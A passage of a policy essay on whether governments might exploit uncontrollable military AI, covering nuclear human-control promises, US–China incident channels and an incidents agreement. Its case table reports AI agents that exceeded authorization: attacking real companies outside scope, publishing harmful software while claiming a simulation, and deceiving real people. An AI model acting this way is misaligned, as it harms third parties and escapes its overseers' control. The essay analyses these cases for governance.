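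The public knows so much about the Tornado partly because the dead were British and Britain held its own inquiry. When a drone kills enemy soldiers or villagers by mistake, its owner has little reason to publish anything. The owner may not know what happened either, since a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own records.

### Which cases were accidents

Telling an accident from AI initiative requires knowing whether the AI would have stopped the attack if it had understood the situation correctly. Anthropic came close to testing this by restarting its models partway through the incidents, giving them clearer evidence that their targets were real, and observing what they did.

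| Case | What the system did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Accident |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | Attacked a real company, then stopped on concluding it was real | Closer to an accident, though most re-runs continued the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Mixed, since clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue |
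| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software while insisting that it was in a simulation | Mostly initiative, since only unmistakable evidence made it stop |
| AISI's agents | Deceived real people to solve an exercise | Probably initiative, though it is unclear whether they took the people to be real |
| Hugging Face | Attacked a company after many agents had noted that this was out of scope | Initiative |

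Some of these systems have therefore taken serious hostile action on their own initiative. But the developers and AISI had told them to attack something, and they attacked the wrong target or went much too far. The October agents that probed Epoch AI would be a clearer case of AI acting on its own initiative, because nobody had asked them to hack, but the best account of their instructions comes from a blog.

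None of this establishes how a military system would behave in a crisis. The models in these tests were general-purpose programs with weakened safeguards, some were attempting tasks they could not complete, and they controlled no weapons. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A military developer might impose stricter limits, or might remove limits to make its drones harder to jam. OpenAI's agents caused the most trouble when they kept working on tasks that had no solution, and an order to keep a strait open against a stronger navy could also be impossible to carry out.

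## What governments say and do about control of military AI

A government can end up with drones that it cannot reliably recall for three reasons. It may want its rival to fear them. It may want drones that keep fighting when the rival jams their radio links, and accept weaker control as a result. Or it may overestimate its control. The blockading navy would face much the same danger in each case, but only a government that wanted the danger would be making the threat Schelling described.

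No government is known to have created a risk of uncontrollable AI escalation on purpose. Schelling would not have expected one to admit it, so the lack of admissions is weak evidence that none has. Governments' promises, their officers' writing for one another, and their demands on the companies that build their software are more informative.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects similar promises from seven nuclear-armed states, but none from North Korea or Israel.

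| State | Promise | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026, to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use | How closely people must check what software tells the president |
| Russia | In 2026, that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in nuclear matters | Whether a person must approve every launch |
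| China | In November 2025, that humans take "ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons stay under human control | Which weapons are relevant |
| Britain | In June 2022, to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" | What software may do below the political level |
| France | In August 2022, with the United States and Britain, to keep human control of all critical actions | Which actions are critical |
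| India | In February 2026, that nuclear decisions will remain under human control | How far software may shape the warning |
| Pakistan | In reply to a UN resolution, that it supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | Whether Pakistan has bound itself |

A person can approve every launch and still depend on software for the reason to launch. The American promise covers that dependence because it includes the information that reaches the president. The version Congress wrote into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 covers only human action in carrying out the president's decisions, so an officer could satisfy it by approving whatever the warning software recommended.

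Governments have done little to settle such questions. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds limited clarity about national positions and about terms such as "human control." According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle of human control. Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "predictability" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. That may be ordinary legal caution, but it also leaves Russia less constrained.

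These promises barely apply to the drones in the strait, which carry no nuclear weapons, but they give a rival somewhat less reason to fear that a sinking would lead to nuclear war.

### Rules for other weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The appropriate level may be low. Supervised guns that defend a crewed ship, like the Phalanx, need no special approval. For most other weapons that pick and attack targets alone, senior officials must agree before development begins and again before the weapon enters service.

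The directive would make it difficult to justify a drone that nobody can recall. A weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new orders. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, which is most likely in a crisis.

The United States has also promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. States that endorse it agree, without legal obligation, that they should be able to detect unintended behavior in military AI and switch off systems that show it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) counts sixty endorsing countries. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. The first draft included a request that nuclear states keep humans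 in control of nuclear use, but the version that other countries endorsed did not.

The most ambitious promise so far may be the one Donald Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two ways on television the next day. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The difference would matter in the strait, where a president who approved sending 300 drones would satisfy the second version even if software then chose every target.

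No written statement from the talks includes Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI," for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese account was more general: Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control," according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI, also without details, and a meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts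 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The American–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have also begun to prepare for AI systems that act without orders. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and the texts differ mainly in whether they call the technology SI or AI.

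In mid-November the two governments still had to decide how the channel would work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether they had defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought the hotline could be a step in the right direction. He pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems and wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. After a sinking, the drones' owner would have the same difficulty assuring the other side that the attack was not deliberate.

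The channel also depends on each government finding out what its own companies' AI systems have done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. OpenAI did not connect its agents to their attack on Hugging Face until a week later, so Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing during that week.

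Finance and trade officials have led the US-China AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, and the next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

The US and Chinese militaries have their own contacts. In November 2026 their officers met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). If a drone sank a ship, these officers would probably hear about it before the trade officials did. A message that the attack was a mistake would be more convincing if it came through both the officers and the trade officials and their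 accounts agreed.

### What Chinese and Russian officers write

Chinese military writers treat war as something that commanders can and should control. Textbooks from the country's military academies discuss "war control," which includes preventing crises, limiting how far a war spreads and ending it on favorable terms. *War Control* (2017), Burgess Laird's study for the Center for a New American Security, reviews these writings. A commander who followed them would have little reason to choose a weapon for being uncontrollable.

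Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese sources and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). The experts doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel warn that this confidence may make it harder for China to notice the risk of nuclear escalation. A government with these beliefs seems unlikely to create an uncontrolled danger on purpose but might well create one without realizing it.

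Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has also sought AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on what humans must decide, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves recommendations he has no time to check may believe he is controlling the war when he is not.

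Russian military writing is closer to Schelling's idea because it makes more use of fear. *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (2020), a study by Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds for the American research organization CNA, describes this writing. Russian strategists write about applying force in doses, such as a demonstration, then a strike on one valuable target, then a larger group of strikes, until the enemy decides that continuing is not worth it. The enemy is supposed to fear the next dose. But the Russian command chooses the size and timing of each dose, and drones that fired without its orders would disrupt its calculations.

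Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet retaliation system whose designers gave up some control because they feared losing control entirely. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would first try to reach the General Staff and would pass launch authority to local commanders only if nobody answered.

According to these scholars, neither country's published strategy recommends losing control as a way to frighten an enemy. This is stronger evidence than a diplomatic statement would be, because officers are supposed to act on the strategy they are taught. But it isn't conclusive, since a government could keep such a plan out of its textbooks, and leaders sometimes ignore their own doctrine.

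### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 showed how strongly a government can resist outside limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

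The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a private company should not decide which lawful uses were allowed. That position is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which lets the department decide how much human judgment to require. The government punished a supplier for insisting on a limit that the government said it had no plans to cross, but the dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon.

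Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic suggested that unreliability might make a weapon useful. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic because it wanted freedom to use a powerful tool and was prepared to judge the tool's reliability for itself. A government can come to tolerate the risk of unreliable weapons in this way. Other suppliers could see that Anthropic suffered for refusing, and some may now be slower to warn the Pentagon that their software is not ready.

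### Who might still be tempted

Horowitz's argument about second strikes explains why some nuclear states would automate more than others. Suppose a government thinks a serious crisis would bring a 5 per cent chance of a surprise attack that left it unable to retaliate. Automating its forces would cut this to 1 per cent but add a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken launch. If both outcomes are equally bad, automation lowers the total risk from 5 to 3 per cent. A government with well-hidden submarines might start with a risk of only 0.5 per cent. Even if automation removed that risk, it would add a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, so this government should leave people in charge.

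Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green had already made a version of this argument about weaker nuclear states in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). In the 2026 article, Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted by automation. He connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its weaker conventional forces. By contrast, the general in charge of American bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop" and planned for a crew on the new B-21. Because few examples exist, Horowitz leaves it to future evidence whether the pattern holds.

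His argument concerns nuclear forces, and a state that handles those carefully can still be careless with drones. A government that trusts its nuclear-armed submarines may even take more risks in a strait, because it doubts a rival would dare let the fighting go nuclear.

The type of government may matter too. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers could turn to AI, because a few loyal operators can command many machines and software will not refuse a nuclear order. But such a ruler wants more control over his forces, so drones that attacked without orders would probably alarm him. He could still end up with them if his engineers were afraid to tell him about faults.

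Horowitz argues that people tend to overestimate what a technology can do early in its life, and that those who know a little about AI are especially prone to this. Military leaders who have had a little training and seen an impressive demonstration may then run a risk they don't know about. He proposes better education for everyone from warning officers to senior politicians. A government that wanted to use this risk as a threat would have no use for such education, except perhaps to learn how to convince others that the risk was real.

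The temptation to break a promise of human control is clearest for a leader who is about to lose. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that all nuclear powers would keep such promises, because the Soviet system is a precedent and automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Under Powell's formula for resolve, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, the drones' owner should accept a risk of at most 2/(2 + 48), or 4 per cent. If its president expects to lose power and go to prison once the island falls, a personal loss of 30, his limit becomes (2 + 30)/(2 + 48), or 64 per cent.

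Such a leader might remove the drones' limits because he needed them to win, not to send a signal. He might also notice that the navy had become nervous and take advantage of it. A government can go from tolerating a danger to exploiting it without changing the drones. That possibility worries me more than a plan made in peacetime, because peacetime planners have little reason to want weapons they can't trust.

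### How much a promise reveals

A government that meant to exploit the danger of uncontrollable AI escalation would probably promise human control, as other governments do. Suppose one nuclear government in ten has this intention, and that 80 per cent of those governments would make the promise, compared with 95 per cent of the rest. An outsider who hears a government make the promise should then lower the estimated probability that it has this intention only from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent.

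Promises can still have effects at home. An officer who objects to removing a recall link can point to the published policy, and a minister who orders it anyway has to explain himself. Staff at an AI company or a defence ministry may leak the order because it contradicts what their government has said in public. This makes a policy of deliberately giving up control politically riskier, especially in a country with a free press, but does not prevent it.

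A secret policy of accepting the danger would frighten a rival only if the rival learned of it. The government could keep promising control in public while its ambassador mentioned privately that the drones had become difficult to manage, much as Robert Kennedy spoke to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the generals during the Cuban missile crisis. Historians might not find a record of the conversation for decades. Rivals would learn more from what a government buys and practises. Spending on jam-resistant recall links, exercises in which crews call the drones home, and engineers with the authority to ground a faulty fleet all suggest that a government wants control, and they are harder to fake than a statement in a white paper. If these measures were missing, rivals could not tell from that alone whether the government wanted the danger or had been careless.

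### An agreement on incidents, and what it would cost

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules and notifications to keep encounters between their ships from escalating. He thinks the 1972 agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the AI version, governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other about malfunctions. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

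Such an agreement for the strait might require the owner to announce where its drones operate without human approval and to make them return home after an hour without contact. If a drone attacked, the owner would have to hand over its records within a day and ground the others that ran the same software.

Sharing information about the control of military AI would be risky for every government, because rivals could use it to defeat that government's drones or to make their own AI more reliable. Horowitz expects this to make the United States especially cautious towards China. He suggests starting with safety measures that don't improve a weapon's performance, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but says it is still unclear how this would work technically.

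The new rules would benefit a government that had only tolerated the risk, because its drones would be less likely to start a war it didn't want. But a government that relied on the risk would lose its leverage. In the earlier example, the navy leaves when the risk of war is 3 per cent. If the rules halved the risk to 1.5 per cent, staying would be worth 0.985 × 1 − 0.015 × 49, or 0.25, to the navy's government. The blockade would continue, and the owner would have to find another way to keep the island.

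The owner could try to use the agreement itself to pressure the navy. It might report through the official channel that it had lost contact with forty drones, and add that the navy would be wise to leave. Because the channel exists for true reports of this kind, the navy would have to decide quickly whether to believe it. The agreement could discourage false reports by requiring the owner to give the drones' last known positions and to let the other side shoot them down without retaliation. An owner that had really lost control would have good reason to accept these terms, but one that was bluffing would be giving up forty working drones.
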